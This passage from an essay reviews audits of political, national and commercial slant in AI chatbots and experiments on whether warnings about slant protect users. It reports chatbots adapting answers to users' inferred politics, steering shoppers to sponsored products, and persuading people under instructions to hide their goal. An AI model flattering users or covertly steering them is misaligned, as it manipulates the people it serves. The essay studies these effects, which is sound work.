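No model was mostly against any of the 107 proposals, probably because of how the researchers worded the tasks. Their example of a neutral prompt is to write an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is already one-sided. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. Every model received the same prompts, so the differences between models are better evidence of lean than any model's score by itself.

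All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. This comparison calls for the same caution, because none of the differences in distance between parties remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the results as showing that most models sit near the centre of Swedish politics.

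Part of this closeness to the centre follows from the scoring. The quizzes give each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party on average, and closest to whichever party had the mildest positions, left or right. The actual distances ran from 1.45 to 1.92. For GPT, which was mostly balanced on 77 issues, being "closest" to a party means very little.

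The American results look quite different. In June 2026, Fox News reported on a test by the *Washington Post* in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Grok leaned left more often than right, as did Gab's chatbot Arya, which is marketed as a conservative alternative.

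GPT wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish test but was among the most one-sided in the American one. Both results could be right, because the tests used different questions, languages and definitions, and may have used different versions of the models. Users therefore have little reason to apply the Swedish figure in the United States or the American figure of 80% in Sweden.

The two tests are easier to reconcile on Grok, which can be well to the right of other assistants and still give left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones if the others lean further left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes and found that chatbots had not changed much with the politics of Washington, with Grok the only noticeable exception. In the Chalmers announcement, the researcher Moa Johansson connects Grok's answers to Musk's stated wish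 for a model closer to his own views. Grok's position to the right of other assistants fits that explanation, though the tests can't confirm it.

### The developers' tests of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias. Each company wrote its own definition and used its own model as the main grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from highly charged liberal to highly charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's language, giving political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5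 models reduced bias by about 30%.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred is political, 0.01% of all responses could be 1% of the political ones. The test leaves out web search, which can also introduce a slant.

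Anthropic compared its models with its competitors' using 1,350 pairs of requests it wrote on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

The comparison favours Claude in one respect, because Anthropic ran it with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. But when Claude graded the answers, it scored two competitors slightly above itself, so it didn't simply rate Anthropic's models highest. GPT-5's grades ranked the models in broadly the same way, with a correlation of 0.86.

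Helping both sides equally is a virtue in an assistant, but an assistant that does so can still show a strong slant when nobody has asked it to argue a case. Anthropic came closer to measuring that slant when it counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers and Grok 4 in 34%. Anthropic notes that its questions were mainly about American politics and that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

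Both companies wrote about political bias again before the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) includes a section on measuring and preventing it. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company monitors its models for bias and is a leader in such evaluations, but gives no new scores. A user who wants to know how a current ChatGPT model leans therefore has to rely mainly on outside tests.

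### National slant

The best-documented national slant is that of Chinese models on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. The US agency NIST found more Communist Party talking points in Moonshot's answers in Chinese than in English. NIST belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, and its test looked for Chinese talking points, so it couldn't detect a slant towards Washington. But the China Media Project also found pro-Chinese slants with its own tests, as did Bladon and Bent with theirs.

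Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) summarise the wider literature in *We're Cooked!*. They cite Buyl and colleagues' paper "Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators", whose title is its conclusion. Bladon and Bent add that the language of the prompt amplifies the slant that later training produces.

Gorovaia and colleagues cite two other studies that apply to the student in Athens. Li and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to favour the territorial claims of the country whose language the user writes in. Kim and Kim (2025) found that models adapt to the user's language on factual questions, but that the culture in which the model was trained matters more on politically disputed ones. For an islet that two countries claim, these findings predict different leanings if the assistant's maker comes from a country with its own position on the dispute.

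Gorovaia and colleagues tested whether national differences appear in a task with no obvious politics. They asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate a recipe into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", so the model had to infer which country the user meant. All eight translated into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and into Arabic when it was in Hebrew.

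The four Chinese models behaved very similarly and usually picked a language without comment, while Claude and GPT-5 more often asked the user to clarify. But when GPT-5 did pick a language, its choices were closer to the Chinese models' than to the other American models'. No model favoured the language of its maker's country. A company's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how its model behaves on subjects where that country's government and public have no position.

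The experiment tested 1,568 different combinations of request and model. The researchers ran each combination ten times with the randomness turned off, so the total of 15,680 responses is misleading, since most of the repeats probably added almost nothing. They report no significance tests, and they warn against treating a choice of language as an endorsement of anyone's politics.

### Commercial slant

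A commercial slant is easier to measure than a political one, because the auditor doesn't have to define a neutral answer. Wu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested usually recommended a sponsored flight even though it cost nearly twice as much, which made it a worse choice whatever the user's politics.

The evidence that models favour their own makers is more mixed. Claude did so in the investment test by Betley and colleagues, but GPT and Gemini did not. The experiments with the fictional assistant Kingo suggest that self-preference may depend on the identity an operator gives a model as well as on who trained it. If so, a shop's assistant built on Claude might favour the shop rather than Anthropic.

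Once users know who the sponsor is, they can assume the slant favors it, since no plausible sponsor pays to have its products ranked lower. The flight experiment shows what models do when an operator asks them to favor a sponsor, but it doesn't measure how many operators ask. The developers' political tests don't detect sponsorship slant, so an assistant could show none of the five faults OpenAI tests for and still recommend a worse flight because it is sponsored. OpenAI's ban on political advertisements in ChatGPT prevents one kind of commercial slant from becoming political, but it doesn't cover ordinary advertising.

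### How wording and personal history change the slant

The audits so far mostly assign each model one position per question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested how much that position changes with the user's wording. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and put them to ten models. The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia.

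Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and in 4.2% for three closed models. More often, the answer stayed on the same side but became stronger or weaker. Across all the models, answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The difference was largest for the war in Gaza and gun control, at more than one point, and smallest for immigration.

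The closed models varied widely in how often they changed sides. GPT-6 Luna did so in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%, so the average for closed models doesn't show that they are steady in general. The open-weight models averaged 24.0% for multiple choice and 9.8% for open questions, but the open-question figure ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI judge scored the answers.

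Questions that contained an assumption had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. One version might mention pressure on public services before asking about immigration, and another might mention economic growth. Some of the change in answers may be legitimate, because immigration can both strain services and help the economy, and answers that reflect both points aren't contradictory. Comparing loaded terms gives better evidence of slant, although "illegal" and "undocumented" don't mean exactly the same thing either.

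When the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative, every model that gave enough usable answers also moved towards the user's side. The gap between the answers given to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Gemini answered only 59% of these prompts, and it answered less often when the user was described as conservative. That difference could itself be a slant, and averaging only the answers it gave would hide it.

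Wording from the side that liberals tend to favour moved answers 0.74 points from their starting position, while wording from the other side moved them only 0.23. OpenAI similarly found that highly charged liberal questions reduced its own models' objectivity more than highly charged conservative ones did. The two tests had similar results despite using different questions and graders, but in both it is hard to be sure that the liberal and conservative wordings were equally loaded.

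People seldom state their politics in a prompt, but an assistant may pick up hints. *AI Pandering* (2026) had AI-simulated users talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating an ideology. It found that both chatbots adapted to the politics they could infer, although the facts about vaccine safety, at least, are the same for every user.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is the most realistic test. It tested ChatGPT on the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension put the same questions to each account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could separate the effect of memory from random variation. Two AI judges,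 from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The sources and tone didn't change noticeably, so the difference seems to lie in what the answers emphasised, which a user would find very hard to notice from a single answer.

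A tenth of a point is far smaller than the effects Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found, even allowing for the different scales. One likely reason is that a sentence stating the user's ideology is a much stronger signal than scattered hints in old conversations. The Princeton figure may also be somewhat low for everyday use. Every participant asked questions written by political scientists, so the users' own loaded wording had no effect. ChatGPT can also often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change.

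An MIT team has studied the same problem for longer. Its study of the 2024 election found that answers tended to shift when a user wrote something like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" (Fortune, 2025). The second example seems to conflict with the finding that race made little difference, but the studies covered different models and questions. In 2026 the MIT researchers told the *New York Times* that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

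### Partisan websites as sources

A balanced model can still pass on a slant from the pages it finds. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

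One of the sites was the *Alaska Independent*, which belongs to American Independent Media and has no connection with the real local paper, the *Juneau Independent*. A reader who saw the name in a chatbot's answer would probably assume the two were connected.

Each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of them (70.8%) and Grok in 7 (29.2%). ChatGPT led the next chatbots, Copilot and Perplexity, by only four answers, so the order could easily change in another test. The questions involved sites that NewsGuard had chosen, so the overall rate of 48.2% doesn't estimate how often chatbots cite partisan sites when answering ordinary election questions.

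Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published far more during the period, so the chatbots didn't necessarily favor the left. A search engine that returned pages in proportion to what existed would produce the same imbalance. The user gets the same slant either way, but if it comes from the search results, switching to another model with the same kind of search wouldn't remove it.

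NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Nobody has independently repeated the audit. Still, anyone can check whether an answer cites a given site and mentions its owner, so the count is harder to distort than a rating of tone. The audit didn't test whether the answers favored the cited sites' positions.

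### Which slants a user can treat as known

The clearest known slant is that of Chinese models on the subject of China, especially in Chinese. Auditors with different methods and interests agree on it. The host or later training can remove it, as Amazon's copy of DeepSeek-R1 showed.

It is also reasonably well established that Grok is to the right of other assistants on migration, crime and gender, but this doesn't establish how far it is from the truth or the political centre. Grok has also changed between versions, so an old audit may no longer hold.

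Most of the popular models appear to lean left on American politics. The evidence includes the *Post*'s count of arguments, the comparison with the two parties and readers' own impressions, though Gemini is an exception in the *Post*'s test. The size of the lean is not known. Users in Sweden have no good evidence that any of the six models favours a particular party.

Auditors have found a lean towards the user more consistently than any other. It appears in models from many companies, in both multiple choice and open text, and, more weakly, in real accounts. It is also the easiest lean to overlook, because a user is unlikely to think an answer is slanted when it shares her view.

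Amayuelas and colleagues found that nearly all models lean the same way on gender, immigration and climate change. In the Swedish test, DeepSeek differed from the Western models about as much as they differed from one another. Some of that similarity may reflect good arguments that any competent writer would find, but it still means a Chinese assistant offers little counterweight on Swedish taxes or schools, even if it differs greatly on Taiwan. Grok is a better counterweight on migration, crime and gender, so when it agrees with Claude on one of these subjects, that counts for more than agreement between Claude and Gemini.

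None of the audits described here tested the student's question about the islets. The slants most likely to affect the answers she gets are towards the country whose language she writes in and towards the views she seems to hold. All three of her assistants may well have both slants, whichever companies made them.

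## Experiments on people advised by one slanted AI system

Knowing which way her assistants probably lean helps the student in Athens only if she uses that knowledge well. Several research teams have given people a slanted AI adviser, warned some of them about the slant, and measured how far their opinions moved. The advice often shifted people's opinions, and some warnings roughly halved the effect. It is much less clear whether the warnings led people to doubt the answers that deserved doubt.

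### Slanted advice without a warning

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5, an early model. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. In one task, people gave their opinion on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900, before and after asking the model about them. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and revised their plan after showing it to the model.

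People mostly moved towards the model's side, even when it was opposite to their own. Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 points on average and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The liberal model had no extra effect on topics that liberals usually support, because even the neutral model moved people to the left on those.

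About 54% of the people who used a slanted model noticed the slant, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing it reduced its effect. This evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, because the sample was small and noticing wasn't randomly assigned. The people who noticed may have had the most one-sided conversations, which would hide any benefit of noticing.

Fisher and colleagues told their models to take a side. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, also tested models without such instructions. They had 1,523 Americans consider gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and for each topic they chose models whose earlier answers leaned clearly left or right. Attitudes moved over 10 percentage points further when a system prompt told the model to argue for one side than when the same models received no such instruction. Without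 that instruction, the models had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people resist a slant nobody has asked for. A model that takes a side on a questionnaire may well give a balanced answer in conversation, so these participants may not have seen much slant. Also, people are presumably easier to persuade on new subjects, and most Americans have heard a lot about gun control but very little about covenant marriage.

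An AI system's slant can also influence people when it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and always favoured the same side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

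A later experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues makes it less likely that people in the earlier one changed their views only because writing down a position persuaded them of it. The later experiment covered issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that even people who accepted none of the autocomplete suggestions moved. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect, so the way the arguments were presented seems to have mattered as well as their content.

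The largest effect comes from a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. Among people using a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% of that group said they had noticed any steering.

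The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. People who had been steered were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The experiment therefore shows how easily a chatbot can direct a choice, but not that the choice was a bad one. People may be harder to steer when the sponsored option costs nearly twice as much, as it did in the flight simulation by Wu and colleagues.

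### Warnings that weakened the effect

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people hear that a model is biased against their party. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, which was instructed to stay truthful, then tried over three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view.

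Before the conversation, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version of the message added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party.

People who read no message moved 1.20 points towards the economists on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger message reduced this shift by 28%, to 0.86 points (plausible range 16% to 40%), and the lighter one reduced it by 23%. A third message, which said that AI systems may be biased in unspecified ways despite their makers' efforts, made no detectable difference.

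If the economists are right, the messages made people less accurate. Without a message, 34.4% of participants gave up the mistaken belief altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger message. Democrats and Republicans read opposite claims about ChatGPT, which can't both describe its overall lean, but the effect didn't differ significantly between the parties. Audits suggest that most popular models lean left on American politics, so the Democrats were probably discounting ChatGPT's answers for a slant it didn't have.

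Transcripts of the conversations suggest why the message worked. People who had read the stronger version wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as people defending their party's side against an outsider. That differs from working out how far to believe a slanted source, although it can reduce persuasion just as much.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that didn't mention political parties. It told people that a language model can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can instruct it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model then tried to change their minds about housing policy or one of fifteen other political questions. It nearly always argued against the view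 the person had given at the start. Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%, from about 8 points out of 100 without a warning.

In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

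Knowing the direction of a slant can still be useful. When a model is instructed to argue for one side, its first reply makes that side clear, so people who got the specific warning learned only what they were about to find out anyway. Knowing the direction should matter more when a slant is too small to notice in a single answer, as in the Princeton test, where ChatGPT's memory moved its answers by a tenth of a point.

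A third experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), compared two kinds of disclosure. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label that followed the European Union's design, so the label did not reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect. Nearly everyone in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

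A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the policy it would promote, the method it would use and an order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. All participants had learned that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so knowing this did not prevent a shift of more than 12 points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they tested the disclosure only as a whole, without separating the chatbot's goal from the order to hide it. The order may account for much of the effect, because people tend to resent concealment. If so, a company that openly disclosed its chatbot's purpose, and had no such order to reveal, might see a smaller drop.

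These results are consistent if people react mainly to signs of a motive. Of the two messages that didn't say which way the AI leaned, DiGiuseppe and Robison's described bias as a flaw that developers were trying to fix and made no difference, while Orchinik and Rand's raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation and halved the effect. The message about party bias fits less well, since its lighter version said the bias might be inadvertent, but a link with the rival party may be enough to make people suspicious.

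### Warnings that did little

In Williams-Ceci's experiments with writing suggestions, The Transmitter reports, other warnings about the bias failed whether people heard them before or after writing. Most people described the slanted suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

Salvi and colleagues told one group of shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The difference could be chance, since the published margins of error allow for a true reduction of anything from nothing to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the share far above the 22.4% who chose a sponsored book using the search engine.

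A warning about flattery did no better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people describe a real quarrel to a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it slightly less objective than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure they had been right and no more willing to make amends.

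Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of the AI without changing its influence. The data support this fairly well for willingness to make amends, but less well for people's belief that they were right. The warning lowered that belief by 0.08 standard deviations and the AI's perceived objectivity by 0.11. These effects are similar in size, though only the second is statistically significant. Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence the chatbot had to begin with.

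Telling people where a model comes from may not protect them either. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same model, GPT-4o, to 403 Americans as either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Before the debates, participants thought the Chinese version had less goodwill and integrity but was equally competent. After three rounds, they had moved about equally far towards the model's position whichever version they debated. The study excluded anyone who couldn't recall the model's name and country, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

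Every warning that worked was about a chatbot that openly argued for a position, and mentioned the chatbot's motives or loyalties. In most cases where a warning failed, the AI was finishing someone's sentence, recommending a book or taking the user's side in a quarrel. People may find it easier to resist an AI that argues with them than one that helps them. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments compares the two directly and the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, a warning would help the student least when her assistant tells her what she hoped to hear about the islets.

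### Distrusting a source or correcting for its slant

Someone who learns of a source's slant can discount all of its answers (a blanket discount) or discount only the answers its slant would predict (a directional discount). A directional discount gives full weight, or more, to answers that go against the slant, and it is the better response when the slant is known. For example, a "no" about the survey map from the student's Greek-leaning assistant is much stronger evidence than a "yes", and a blanket discount would give that "no" too little weight.

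If a source only argues in the direction of its slant, both responses make it less persuasive, so they can't be told apart. To distinguish them, an experiment has to include advice that goes against the stated slant, but few experiments do.

| Experiment | What people learned about the AI | Change in its influence | Advice against the stated slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It leans towards the other party | 28% smaller | On some topics |
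| Orchinik and Rand | It may be trying to persuade | 48% smaller | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its goal and instructions | About half | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | It may agree with users who are wrong | No reliable change | None |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books it promotes | No clear change | Unsponsored books were also on offer |
| Liu and colleagues | A Chinese company made it | No detectable change | Topics had little to do with China |

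Orchinik and Rand argue that their warning protected people specifically against political persuasion, because it didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI in general. But people can still trust AI in general while disbelieving everything one chatbot tells them. After the warning, participants never used a balanced chatbot, or one that conceded a point to the other side, so the warning might have reduced the influence of good advice just as much. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing whether warnings preserve the benefits of accurate AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning reduced the influence of truthful advice, and trust in AI chatbots in general also fell slightly.

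That experiment also comes close to the missing test, though not by design. Some participants, such as Republicans who supported rent control, held a mistaken belief that went against their party's line. These Republicans had read that ChatGPT leaned left, and then saw it argue against a left-wing policy. Someone who applied a directional discount would have found that argument more convincing than usual. Yet the warning still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether the belief fitted the person's party, which looks more like a blanket discount.

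The test is rough. It works only if participants recognised which party each argument favoured. The researchers also counted Republicans who worry about trade deficits or want people to buy American as out of line with their party, although Donald Trump has made both into Republican causes. Those Republicans may have expected a supposedly left-leaning ChatGPT to defend trade deficits.

A small writing experiment provides further evidence of a blanket discount. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short pieces, on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, with an AI that suggested text. Some first saw a chart of the AI's "values", based on GPT-4o's answers to questions from an international survey about trust, security, religion and social matters. Seeing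 the chart reduced the AI-written share of the finished text by about 20%. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so people weren't just rejecting the ones that reflected them. But they may have wanted to sound more like themselves, and how much of the AI's text they used doesn't measure how much they believed it.

The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had the most precise information of all, because labels showed which books the chatbot was slanted towards. If they had ignored its enthusiasm for those books and listened to what it said about the rest, they would have chosen sponsored books about as often as people did without any persuasion, roughly a quarter of the time. Instead, more than half chose one. That isn't necessarily foolish when the sponsored books are just as good, but it suggests that people may not discount slanted advice much even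 when they know exactly which advice is slanted.

The result for "ZhengheAI" is harder to interpret than it seems, because the topics were whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security and whether social media makes people stupid. A user who had followed the audits would expect a Chinese model to be slanted about China, but would have little reason to discount what it said about social media. The people who ignored the label may therefore have been right to do so, even if they hadn't thought about it. A debate about Taiwan would have been a better test.

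*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the right design. In the experiment, 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers decided separately whether the chatbot would agree with the participant. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with her was speaking against its apparent lean, while one from the other party that disagreed was saying what she would expect. If people discount claims that fit a source's lean, the first chatbot should persuade them more.

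But participants' positions hardly moved in any group, so the groups could not be compared on persuasion. The surprises did affect how people felt about the parties. For example, people felt warmer towards the other side after talking to a chatbot from that party that agreed with them. Most such effects had gone when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. In an exploratory comparison, people trusted AI less after a surprising conversation than after one with a chatbot that shared their party and opinion. These results therefore give no sign that people found the chatbot more credible for breaking with its party.

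Newspaper readers seem to adjust for slant better. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, compared how Americans intended to vote before and after newspapers published their endorsements for president. An endorsement of the Democrat moved voters less if it came from a left-leaning paper than if it came from a neutral or right-leaning one. Likewise, an endorsement of the Republican moved them less if it came from a right-leaning paper than if it came from a neutral or left-leaning one. This is consistent with a directional discount, because a blanket discount would have made a slanted paper less influential whichever candidate it endorsed.

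This skill might not carry over to AI, for at least two reasons. Readers can get to know a newspaper's politics over many years, whereas the participants in these experiments read one message and then had one short conversation. An assistant's slant can also change with the wording of a question, the user's apparent politics and the model version, which makes it harder to learn.

An endorsement also gives readers little beyond the newspaper's word, so the source matters a great deal. A chatbot gives reasons, which people can find convincing whoever offers them. If the reasons are true but one-sided, the user, like Worsnip's newspaper readers, doesn't know what is missing. This may be why the people who had read the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment still moved by 6.3 points. They had no reason to take its word, since it would have argued for the policy whatever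 the facts were, but they could still learn from the facts it cited.

For the same reason, nobody can say whether 6.3 points was too much or too little. That depends on how good the chatbot's facts were and what it omitted. To find out whether people discount advice by the right amount, researchers need questions with known answers and an adviser with known error rates.

Part of such a test already exists. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI biased towards one of the two. They changed their minds on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and on almost none where it agreed. They knew only that it was an algorithm trained for the task. Researchers could tell half of the participants which way the AI leaned and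 how often it was wrong in each direction, then compare how much people changed their judgements after each kind of answer with how much Bayes's rule says they should.

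## Experiments on people who consult several sources

Someone who asks three assistants the same question has to judge each answer and notice when one repeats another. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this with human and computer sources, and more recent experiments use panels of AI advisers. People often fail to allow for repetition even when they can see it, but they do much better when the repetition is easy to understand.

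### Four reports from one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (*The Illusion of Consensus*, 2019) gave 240 Americans made-up news articles about Japan's economy. Some people read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving and one predicting that it wouldn't, each citing a different expert. Others read the same five articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A comparison group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

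Four articles citing four different experts raised the average rating by 15 points over the comparison group, and four articles all citing the same expert raised it by 13, so people hardly discounted the repetition. Most could pick the cited experts out of a list, and the pattern was the same among those who did so perfectly, so they had not overlooked the repetition.

One defence of these readers is that four journalists who choose the same expert have each vouched for her, as Barnett's Chad vouches for Beth when he looks into her reliability. To make this less plausible, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax. The students lacked the expertise to check their sources, and every essay in favour gave the same six facts. A single shared source still raised the rating by 11 points, compared with 12 for separate sources. The researchers concede that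 the students might have chosen the shared source because it was the most persuasive. But to justify these ratings, that choice would have to count for about as much as three more sources.

In another version, people first said whether they would find articles more believable if they cited separate sources or the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the shared source. Among the half who chose separate sources, the rating rose by 20 points when the sources were separate and 14 when they were shared. Yousif and colleagues conclude that repetition sways people even after they have said it is weaker evidence. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 79 people, and the six-point gap may well be real, which would mean that people partly discounted the repetition.

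People may also have partly discounted a shared source when they had to identify the sources before giving their rating. Average ratings still didn't differ reliably between people with a shared source and people with separate ones. But when the researchers dropped the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings, people with a shared source were less confident, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

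People did discount repetition when the articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a high school. Reports from several students who each saw the bear raised confidence by 23 points, but several articles quoting the same student raised it by only 4. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest on questions where the truth is hard to know. Another possible explanation is that eyewitnesses are more obviously independent than economists, who may all have studied the same government figures. On either explanation, the question of which country has the better claim to some islets is more like the one about Japan's economy than the one about the bear.

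### How many people correct for overlap

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) used numbers so that there was a right answer, whereas nobody can say exactly how confident the readers of those articles should have been. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for accurate estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was imprecise but right on average. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw A's estimate and three reports, each the average of A's estimate and one other computer's, and knew how the reports were calculated.

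Enke and Zimmermann give an example in which the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. People with overlapping reports saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the missing estimates, since doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. The average of the four original estimates is 7.75, but someone who simply averaged the four numbers on the screen would get about 9.9. That shortcut gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. (The true number was 10, so in this round the mistake would have helped, but only by luck.)

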